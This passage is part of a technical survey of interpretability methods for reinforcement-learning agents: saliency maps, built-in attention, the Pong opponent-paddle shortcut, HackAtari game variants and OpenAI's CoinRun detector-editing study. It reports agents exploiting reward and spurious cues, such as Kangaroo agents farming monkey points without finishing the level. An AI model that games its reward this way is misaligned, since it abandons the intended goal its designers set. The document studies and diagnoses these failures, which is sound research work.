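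The choice of saliency method also affects the figures. In the custom Pong games, the gradient and blur methods placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed much more of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues preferred relevance propagation partly for this reason. But a map that outlines objects neatly is easier to read, not necessarily more accurate, so the behavioural tests are important.

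### Comparisons with human gaze

Another approach is to compare an agent's saliency map with where skilled people look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for PPO agents on six Atari games. They used eye-tracking recordings of experts who played the games almost frame by frame, with time to look at each picture. Agents often get into situations that experts avoid, so the researchers trained a second network to predict where an expert would look on any screen. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56 on recordings it hadn't trained on.

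Before training, an agent's attention map, made with the blur method, had a correlation of 0.170 with the predicted human map, because even a random network responds to edges and bright objects. After training, the correlation was 0.320. During training, similarity to the human map rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. Similarity to a map of moving objects correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.40.

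A correlation of 0.320 is still low, and human gaze isn't a perfect standard. People can remember where things are without looking at them, whereas an agent without memory has to get everything from the current input. The link with the score also doesn't show that looking at the right things causes better play, since many properties of a network change as it trains.

The comparison is more informative for mistakes. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's attention was less human-like in these frames than in ordinary play. In one example, it failed to attend to the enemy that an expert would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, attention was more human-like before a failure. A Ms. Pac-Man agent could attend to the approaching ghost and still run into it. Missing the enemy suggests a problem with perception,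 while running into a ghost despite attending to it suggests a problem with the choice of action. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations need testing by changing the game.

They also found that the discount factor affects what agents attend to. With γ = 0.9, a Breakout agent attended mainly to the ball. With γ = 0.9999, which makes distant rewards count almost fully, it attended to the display of remaining lives. Attention was most human-like at γ = 0.9, and agents trained with it scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man than agents with the usual 0.99. In Seaquest, the agents with higher γ attended to the oxygen gauge when an enemy was about to hit them.

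### Attention as part of the network

All the maps so far come from tests on a finished network. Some researchers instead build a layer into the network that has to select parts of the image, so that the map is a by-product of every decision. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, designed an agent of this type. Its encoder turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Each position has a *key*, a short list of numbers used for matching, and a *value*, a longer list with the content to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) An LSTM produces a *query* from its memory of the preceding steps. The layer compares the query with every key:

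match(i, j) = sum over c of query(c) × key(i, j, c)

The spatial softmax from the robot network of Levine and colleagues turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. That network used the weights to average image coordinates, while this one averages content:

answer = sum over all positions of weight(i, j) × value(i, j)

If there are only two positions, with matches of 3 and 0, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the answer consists almost entirely of the first position's content. The sum alone would not preserve location, so Mott and colleagues attach to each position a fixed code for its place. A query can then match a kind of object, a particular place, or a mixture of both.

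The agent makes four such queries per step, and each query's weights form an attention map. Across 57 Atari games, this more interpretable agent had a median score of 407.1% of human level, compared with 284.5% for an agent with the deep encoder from IMPALA and no attention layer.

The maps suggested that in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent attended to the corridors the player might take next. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it seemed to keep its attention on a spot some distance from its own position and to move when a ball or bullet crossed that spot. Mott and colleagues compare this to a trip wire.

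One experiment tested whether attention guided the agent's actions by pasting an extra fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, approached and fired. Since the fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. Like blurring, this edit changed only pixels, but the agent's response is easier to interpret because the edited screen looked like an ordinary Seaquest screen, although this is a single example.

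In a second, more systematic check, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent play on. It played no worse in the four games they tested, so the bright regions contained most of what it needed. The built-in map gives a firmer guarantee than a heat map computed afterwards, because content at a position with zero weight can't enter the answer. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the blur method gave a map similar to the built-in one. It also indicated that one query mainly affected the action and another the value estimate.

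The guarantee applies to grid positions, though, not places on the screen. Each position combines information from a patch 36 pixels wide in the current frame, as in the last convolutional layer of the 2015 Atari network. The encoder's memory also passes information between neighbouring positions from one frame to the next. A bright spot beside an enemy may therefore carry information about something else nearby, or about where the enemy was a moment ago.

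### Do the maps line up with the objects?

To display such a map, researchers usually stretch the grid to the size of the image. Pham and Cangelosi point out in *Pay Attention to What and Where?* that this puts the attention in the wrong place when the patches overlap. In the 2015 Atari network, for example, the last grid has 7 positions across an image 84 pixels wide, so stretching gives each position a strip 12 pixels wide. The first strip is centred on pixel 6, but the patch this position covers is 36 pixels wide and centred on pixel 18. At the right edge, the strip is centred on pixel 78 and the patch on pixel 66. The map is accurate in the middle but off by 12 pixels at the edges, a seventh of the image's width.

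Pham and Cangelosi found such shifts in the maps of Mott and colleagues. In a Space Invaders frame, one query's attention appeared above and to the left of the enemies, and another's below and to the left. The patches also overlap, so an object that falls within several of them can appear several times in the map.

Their solution is an encoder whose first layers use filters that move by their full width, so the patches they cover don't overlap. This divides the 84 by 84 image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each 6 pixels wide. A softmax layer gives each square a weight, and ordinary overlapping layers process the weighted result. In the examples they show, the attention lies directly on the balls, cars and enemies, though they judged this only by eye. The scores were comparable to those of a conventional encoder with attention. Even accurate placement doesn't show what the policy does with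 an object, so Atrey's objection applies to these maps too.

Another way to avoid the shift is to draw the true patch for each position. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) did this in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* by adding an attention layer to the 2015 network. The agent scored about as well as before, but the large patches made its maps very coarse. A second encoder with small patches gave sharp maps but often much lower scores. In Beam Rider it scored 866, against 6,949 for the original network, although the two were about equal in Ms. Pac-Man. Part of the loss probably came from summing over all positions, which the second encoder had to do to fit into memory. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same summing step to the coarse version, its Beam Rider score fell from 6,634 to 3,356.

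They also compared the maps with recorded human eye movements in five games. One measure was the average saliency at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean, so chance is 0. The coarse version scored 0.51 in Breakout and 1.66 in Space Invaders. The sharp version scored 1.39 in Breakout but −0.23 in Space Invaders, slightly worse than chance. Two attention layers from earlier work did better in some games and worse in others, and no design was best overall.

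## Pong and the opponent's paddle

Changing the game can show whether a Pong agent ignores the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found agents that won while relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Both pixel-based and feature-based policies, trained with the same algorithm (PPO), had this fault, but in the feature-based policy the researchers could see the fault by reading the policy and remove it.

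### A paddle that follows the ball

The Atari program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle trails the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player run for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, where 100% means that they lie exactly on a rising straight line.

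A policy can therefore return the ball without using the ball's position. If it keeps its paddle level with the opponent's, the paddle will usually be level with the ball too. This policy earns about the same reward as one that tracks the ball, and the training rules from the first section respond only to reward.

A network may end up using whichever cue is easier to extract. A paddle is 16 pixels high and stays in one column, whereas the ball is tiny, crosses the whole screen and flickers. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the flickering made the paddle the more reliable cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on this general problem, known as *shortcut learning*. According to that research, networks tend to rely on the feature that is simplest to decode, even if another is more informative.

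Agents also learn a shortcut only when its cue rarely fails in training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to decide when to use tools such as search, and varied how often a superficial cue in the prompt matched the type of task. The agents clearly learned the shortcut when the cue matched in at least 80% of the training examples, and the effect largely vanished at 70% and below. This threshold may not apply to video games, but the correlation in Pong is so strong that ordinary play includes almost no examples that would correct the shortcut.

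Delfosse and colleagues call the fault "goal misalignment". It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a different goal in a new setting, because these agents stopped playing competently once the cue was gone.

Heat maps didn't reveal the problem. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would assume that the agent tracks the ball and checks where the opponent is in order to aim past it. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important but didn't show how the agent used it. In the custom Pong games of Beylier and colleagues, A2C agents first attended to the displayed scores, then to the ball, and then to the opponent's paddle. They attended to their own paddle last, at about the time their play improved.

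### Objects, relations and a decision tree

The feature-based agents that exposed the shortcut are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named quantities through which all information has to pass on its way to the output. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. The object stage turns recent frames into a list of objects with their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size and colour.
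2. The relation stage applies fixed formulas to this list. They calculate, for example, an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. The action stage chooses a move from these quantities. During training, it is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Afterwards, a decision tree learns to imitate the network, using a method that a later section explains.

The trees depend on the relations from the second stage. Without them, the trees' scores fell in six of nine Atari games, while the neural version's score fell significantly in only one. A network can compute the distance between two positions by itself, but a tree that compares one quantity at a time can't easily do so.

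A decision tree selects each action through a chain of comparisons that a person can follow. In the game Skiing, for example, one SCoBot steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels. This is sensible, since the skier has to pass between two flags. In Pong, the decision that Delfosse and colleagues examined depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

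The Pong position from the first section shows why such a rule works so well. The agent's paddle is at row 41, the opponent's is at row 33, and the ball will arrive at row 19. The opponent is eight rows higher, so a rule that follows its paddle correctly moves up. If the opponent were at row 50 and the ball's path were the same, the rule would move down and miss. A person reading the tree can predict this mistake because the comparison doesn't include the ball.

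One path through a tree applies only to the situations that lead down it, and other branches may use the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore concluded only that the agent largely ignored the ball, and they tested this in two altered versions of the game.

### Hiding and freezing the opponent

In the first version, the opponent plays normally but is invisible. In the second, the "lazy" opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again once the agent hits the ball back. Neither change makes it harder to return a shot by watching the ball.

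The pixel-based and feature-based agents had trained only on ordinary Pong, where they won comfortably. When the opponent was hidden, both scored about as low as random play, which loses nearly every point. Several DQN agents failed similarly.

The lazy opponent gives clearer evidence about a pixel-based policy than the hidden paddle does. Hiding or blurring a paddle shows the network an unfamiliar picture. With the lazy opponent, the ball and both paddles stay visible, and the main change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball's height. But this combination of positions is rare in ordinary play, so the test doesn't completely rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a drop in performance.

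### Removing the opponent from the input

To repair the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. They also removed other quantities they considered unnecessary, such as colours. The new agent scored an average of 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the original SCoBot and 16.4 for the pixel-based agent. These differences are well within the variation between training runs, so the repair did not measurably lower the SCoBot's score in ordinary Pong.

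The repaired agent also played well against the hidden opponent, as its design implies, because its input is the same whether or not the opponent is visible. The more informative finding is that an agent can win at Pong without knowing where the opponent is. The agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

For a pixel-based policy, an engineer would have to cover the opponent's paddle in every frame and retrain the network. An extra reward might suit such policies better. Delfosse and colleagues rewarded SCoBots for keeping their paddle close to the ball's height, and the resulting agents no longer relied on the opponent. The extra reward also sped up early learning, since an agent starting from random play hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. The ball's position is needed only to calculate the reward during training,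 so in principle this would also work for a policy that sees only pixels. Similarly, *Spurious Tool Use* found that rewarding its agents for using tools only when necessary almost eliminated the shortcut.

Removing the opponent from the image can do harm, because its position can be useful. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a strong Pong agent that uses the opponent's position to send the ball where the opponent is unlikely to reach it. They recorded this agent's games and trained new agents on the recordings, with the opponent's side and the top of the screen covered. The strong agent tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so in the covered recordings central shots seemed to work much better than they really do.

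Ordinary DQN agents failed to learn an effective policy from these recordings. Li and colleagues developed a cautious version, Causal DQN, which calculates a different target for actions that the expert didn't take:

target for the expert's action = reward + γ × best Q in the next situation

target for any other action = lowest possible reward + γ × best Q in the worst next situation

The algorithm samples several situations and uses the one with the lowest value as its estimate of the worst. It assumes the worst about untried actions, so the policy it finds should work whatever the covered part of the screen contained. Its heat map in Pong highlighted only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The repaired SCoBot didn't face this problem because it learned from its own games and always received the ball's full position.

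### Where the object positions came from

In the main experiments, a tool called OCAtari read the objects from the emulator's memory, almost without error, so SCoBots didn't have to find the ball in an image. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari to save computation and to concentrate on how the agents choose actions. The comparison favours the feature-based policy, because the pixel-based one also had to learn to recognize the objects.

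One experiment simulated an imperfect detector by giving each object a 5% chance of going undetected and adding random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained with this noise learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used the neural network in the action stage, not the tree, so the result doesn't show that a readable policy works equally well with this noise.

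If a real detector often missed the small, flickering ball but always found the paddles, the agent would have even more reason to rely on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues note that a detector trained without labels can replace the memory readings when the trained agent plays, but that performance drops.

Even with accurate object positions, the feature-based agents learned some unwanted behaviour from the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both SCoBots and pixel-based agents collected points without completing the level. An extra reward for approaching the baby solved this for the SCoBots. In Skiing, an extra reward for staying close to the flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed. Named quantities made these rewards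 easy to write, but the researchers could still choose the wrong reward.

### Simplified games and human players

The Pong result raised the question of how common such shortcuts are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game runs. To create the lazy opponent, for example, it reads the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

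Most variations are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier tests often made games harder, so a lower score didn't necessarily indicate a bad strategy.

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games, with one variation of each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each, in that order. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

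The main measure compares scores after subtracting what random play would earn:

change = (margin over random in the variation − margin over random in the original) / size of the original margin

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the published scores for Pong, where random play scores −20.6 in both versions. C51 and i-DQN are later variants of DQN.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Change |
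|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO, pixels | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The performance of most pixel-based agents collapsed, as in the 2024 tests, but IMPALA's hardly dropped. A pixel-based policy can therefore avoid depending on the opponent, at least to this extent. The human result amounts to only three points, though it looks impressive as a percentage, and the participants still lost badly. The study measures how well players adapt to a change rather than their overall skill.

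Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in BankHeist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. IMPALA lost more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did worse. Under the formula above, Bowling is one of those ten losses. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, but the score for random play rose from 63 to 90, so IMPALA fell further behind random play.

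Some tiny changes lowered scores. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right reduced DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. The same change reduced PPO's score only from 1,406 to 1,158, so a change can affect agents with the same kind of input very differently.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suspect that IMPALA's training method explains its relative robustness, but their comparison can't confirm this because they used finished IMPALA agents from a public collection and trained the PPO agents themselves. They also describe PPO's encoder in two ways, as the 2015 Atari design and as an IMPALA-style encoder, so it is unclear how much the deeper network contributes.

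### Object-based agents in the same games

HackAtari also tested PPO agents that receive objects instead of the full picture. One of these inputs, the *binary mask*, shows each object as a white box on a black background. The table compares agents given this mask with agents given ordinary pixels and with human players.

| Game and change | PPO, pixels | PPO, binary masks | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
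| Boxing, player turned red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Colour changes ruined the pixel-based policy but barely affected the mask-based one, since masks contain no colours. Both policies failed when the gameplay changed. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the mask-based policy scored no points once the traffic had stopped.

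The tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games and had the smallest average loss of all the agents tested, but they still failed some of the gameplay changes. Using named quantities removes a policy's dependence on colour only if colour isn't one of them, and the policy still has to learn what to do when cars stop.

### What a failure in a changed game proves

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts and chosen the right actions for the wrong reasons. One objection is that a policy can fail in a changed game even if its reasons were good in the original. An agent that learned to cross Freeway by timing the gaps between moving cars has learned the skill the game requires. But it has never seen a frame stack in which no car moves, and its training did not determine what it should do then.

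Difficulty is unlikely to explain why the agents fail in the new versions. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues cite earlier tests in which pixel-based agents trained on the variations reached their usual scores. These tests show that the agents could have learned the simplified games, but they do not explain why a policy trained on the original game fails in them.

Some variations also remove the agents' source of points. In Kangaroo, the reward favoured punching monkeys, so an agent that had learned to punch them scored nothing once they were gone. The agent failed to pursue the game's intended goal because of the reward, not because of a misleading visual cue.

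The human comparison also has limits. Participants always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. A sample instruction page also described what would change ("All cars are stopped"), which the agents weren't told. Practice alone is unlikely to explain an increase from 1,373 to 7,540 in Frostbite, but people also start with years of experience with moving and stationary objects.

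The evidence for the shortcut in Pong is stronger than for most of the other games. A readable decision suggested a specific fault that would make the agents fail when the opponent stopped tracking the ball, and they did fail. The evidence is less direct for the pixel-based policies because nobody read the rule from their weights. A sharper test would freeze the opponent at different heights and check whether the agent's paddle goes to the same height. If it does, the agent is following the opponent, and if not, the unfamiliar situation may have caused the errors in some other way.

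### Object masks and the value of a picture

Pong also provides evidence against the idea that named quantities protect best against shortcuts. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on six kinds of input. Four were masks that keep the objects and blank out everything else, an approach they call OCCAM. Object masks show the objects as they look in the game, binary masks show them as white boxes, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. The other two inputs were ordinary grey frames and a list of named object properties. The table gives the Pong scores of agents trained only on the ordinary game.

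| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Opponent removed from the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey frames | 21 | −4.4 | not tested |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of named properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent given a list of named properties lost every point against the lazy opponent, while all the agents given masks still won on average. The list and the masks both include the opponent's position, so access to it can't by itself explain the difference. Each input had only three training runs, and the results varied widely, from −2 to 20 for binary masks. The order among the masks therefore means little, but the gap between the masks and the list is large.

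Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the robustness to a combination of masking and convolution. A convolutional filter covers a small patch, so it easily detects a ball near the agent's paddle, but the opponent is on the other side of the screen. When the input is a list of numbers, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The agent with grey frames also had convolutional layers and still lost to the lazy opponent. Most of Pong's background is also plain, so it isn't obvious why blanking it out should matter so much.

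The HackAtari study later also found that masks had a large advantage over ordinary pixels. Agents with object masks and agents with binary masks both scored 12 against the lazy opponent, while PPO with pixels scored −15. The agents with masks had trained for 40 million frames and the pixel-based agent for 200 million, so training length may explain part of the difference.

The results contradict the earlier view that fixing the Pong shortcut requires symbolic descriptions of the objects. But the masks still depend on an object detector, and in these experiments OCAtari again supplied the objects. A policy with masks is more robust in this case but not much easier to audit, because it is still a convolutional network and people can't read its decision rules directly, as they can with a SCoBot's tree.

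Masks can also hide something the agent needs. In River Raid, a jet flies along a winding river, and the masks remove the banks. Agents with masks still scored about 8,000 in the original game, probably because they had learned the river's course through repeated play. When the researchers straightened the river, these agents scored between about 2,700 and 2,900, while the agent with grey frames fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. Removing the background, which had protected the policy from a shortcut in Pong, encouraged a different shortcut in River Raid. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, agents with object masks scored 5,880 without seeing the maze walls, compared with 3,174 for agents with grey frames.

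### Learning what causes what

Another approach is to learn how the game works and use that to distinguish causes from correlations. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) argue that a list of objects isn't enough to do this, because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are equally good predictors as long as they move together. Their program, COMET, searches for the equations that update the game's memory.

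COMET begins with the objects on the screen and searches for formulas that link their properties to memory cells. In one example, the ball's height equals the value of a cell minus 14. COMET then searches for the rule that changes this cell and finds that the game adds the value of a second cell at each step. A language model examines the equations and labels the second cell as the ball's vertical speed. The search continues until COMET has found rules for all the cells involved. The result is a *causal world model*, a description of which quantities in the game determine which others.

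COMET correctly identified the ball's horizontal and vertical speed in Pong, but from about 8,000 steps of a game played by a person, it wrongly inferred that the ball's speed directly drives the opponent's paddle. The real rule compares the positions of the ball and the paddle. Since the paddle usually moves at the same speed as the ball, the false rule fitted nearly all the data, and the search selected it because it was simpler.

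The same correlation misled both the game-playing agents and COMET, a program designed to find causes. Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET run experiments, such as changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether this directly changes the opponent's movement. They had already made such changes by hand to check other parts of the model. They present models of Pong and Freeway but don't train a policy on them. The method also needs access to the game's memory, and a robot's surroundings have no such memory to read.

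World models learned from images have a related weakness. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn partly from games simulated by their own models. After training, the researchers froze the models and tested them separately. The agents played Pong well, but their models were much weaker. Training that put more weight on reproducing the important regions of the picture improved four types of model in one test and three in another. The gap between agents and models also appeared across a benchmark of 26 Atari games, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned an accurate model of its game.

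## CoinRun: reading and editing what a policy sees

Every game of Pong looks much the same, so a policy can succeed by relying on a coincidence, such as the opponent's paddle moving with the ball. By contrast, CoinRun, a simple platform game, generates new levels automatically. Researchers have used it to find object detectors inside a pixel-based policy and to disable one of them by hand. Later CoinRun experiments showed that agents trained to collect a coin may run past it.

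### New levels from a seed

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't trained on. The player starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are lava pits, stationary buzzsaws and enemies that move left and right. An attempt ends when the player touches any of these hazards, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. Collecting the coin earns the only reward in the game.

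A number called a seed determines each level. The program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. There are 2³² possible seeds (about 4.3 billion), so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others. The layout varies, but the coin is always at the end of the level.

The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the player. A single image doesn't show motion, so the original version of the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades indicate the player's horizontal and vertical speed.

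Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on different numbers of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | 2015 Atari encoder: training levels | 2015 Atari encoder: new levels | Impala: training levels | Impala: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
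| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels mastered those levels but failed a third of new ones. Agents with the Impala encoder needed thousands of training levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training set.

The Procgen benchmark later included a slightly different CoinRun without the speed squares. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested the effect of always presenting the levels of its games in the same order. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but showed almost no general skill when tested on randomly chosen ones.

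### Tracing the value estimate to objects

In 2020, a team at OpenAI, where CoinRun was developed, published a detailed analysis of one CoinRun policy. The team trained it with PPO for about two billion steps on the original version of the game. The network was a modified Impala encoder with only five convolutional layers and no residual connections. Of these changes, the reduced depth seemed to help interpretation most, because it concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. Each position in that layer has a receptive field of 24 by 24 pixels, less than half the width of the image, so it can respond only to things nearby. The network had no memory, so each decision depended only on the current image.

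The team mainly examined the network's value estimate. Since the coin is the only reward, this estimate is the probability of completing the level, discounted by γ = 0.999 per step. An agent certain to reach the coin in 50 steps would have a value of 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

To find out which responses in the third layer raised or lowered the value, the team used a technique called *integrated gradients*:

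contribution of a unit = its response × average gradient as all responses in the layer rise from 0 to their actual levels

The average matters because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the value estimate rises steadily by 0.1 as a unit's response to a coin goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the response is 2, the gradient there is 0, which suggests that the coin is irrelevant. But from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0.1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.05. The contribution is then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is the correct amount. The contributions of all units in the layer add up to the difference between the actual value estimate and the estimate with the layer set to zero.

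This calculation produces a number for every channel at every position, which is too many to read one by one. To summarize them, the team computed contributions for a few thousand images and arranged them in a table with a row for each position in each image and a column for each of the 32 channels. They simplified the table with *non-negative matrix factorization*, which looks for a few patterns that can be added together to approximate every row. For example, the rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) need only two patterns, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because the second row is twice the first pattern and the third row is three times the second pattern. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the team put positive and negative contributions in separate rows.

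Most of the patterns consisted almost entirely of a single channel. To label them, the team looked at the image patches that produced the strongest responses. One pattern responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, a third to enemies moving left, and a fourth to enemies moving right or to the agent itself. The team then gave each pattern a colour and overlaid it on recordings of play, so viewers could see which objects raised or lowered the value at each moment.

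These labels are approximate. The coin pattern also responded strongly to the speed square in the top left corner when it was white, which meant the player was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in that part of the image, so the same channel could represent both without ambiguity.

The sign of a contribution can also be puzzling. In one image, the buzzsaw pattern raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The team's best guess was that correlations between features caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Either way, the total would be about the same in every training level.

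### False alarms

To find errors in the value estimate, the team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin pattern responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching grey-blue player, seen against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw pattern. A real buzzsaw was also in view, but the false detection had the larger effect. The team called these errors "hallucinations", and they were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

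The overlays also helped explain some failed levels. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air. With no memory of the hidden buzzsaw, the agent steered too far right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

The team selected these cases by hand, so they don't show how often such explanations are correct. A more systematic test was to remove a detector and check whether the agent began to fail as the detector's label predicted.

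### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

If v is the list of channel weights that defines a pattern, and a is the list of channel responses at some position, the edit removes the part of a that points along v:

edited response = a − (a · v / v · v) × v

Here a · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. For a = (5, 5) and v = (3, 4), a · v is 35 and v · v is 25, so the edit subtracts 1.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The team built this subtraction into the next layer's weights, which required no retraining. Most patterns were nearly single channels, so the edit was almost the same as deleting all the weights leading out of one channel.

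They edited one copy of the network to ignore buzzsaws and another to ignore enemies moving left. For comparison, they also ran the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each one failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
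| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing a pattern from the network caused the kind of failure that its label implied. Without the buzzsaw pattern, the agent failed 34 times as often because of buzzsaws and no more often for other reasons. Without the pattern for enemies moving left, it also collided more with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. Most of the saliency claims that Atrey and colleagues reviewed were not followed up with a test like this.

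The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It had (12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. The team briefly tried repeating the procedure, but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

An auditor who finds a clear buzzsaw detector therefore can't assume that it is the only one. The 34-fold increase in failures didn't prove that the agent had lost all ability to detect buzzsaws, and only the test with invisible buzzsaws showed how much it could still detect. Deleting an "opponent" channel to make a pixel-based Pong policy ignore the opponent would pose the same problem, whereas deleting the opponent from a SCoBot's list of objects removed all direct information about the opponent's position.

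### More levels, more readable features

The OpenAI team found clear object detectors only in the third layer. They noticed that objects are also what CoinRun randomizes, by changing where walls, enemies and buzzsaws appear from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorized colour combinations that identify them. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that the team couldn't decipher.

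This led them to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, which predicts that a network's features at one level of abstraction, such as that of colours, objects or rules, will usually be interpretable if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. The reason for the "only if" part is that a network that sees the same few game levels repeatedly can do well by memorizing accidental details, and a detector for an accidental detail is unlikely to correspond to anything a person would name. The "if" part is weaker, since diversity won't produce a coin detector unless coins matter for the task.

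The team tested the hypothesis by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. They extracted eight features from each network, and two researchers rated how consistently each feature picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows the average results, with the range of the four individual ratings in brackets.

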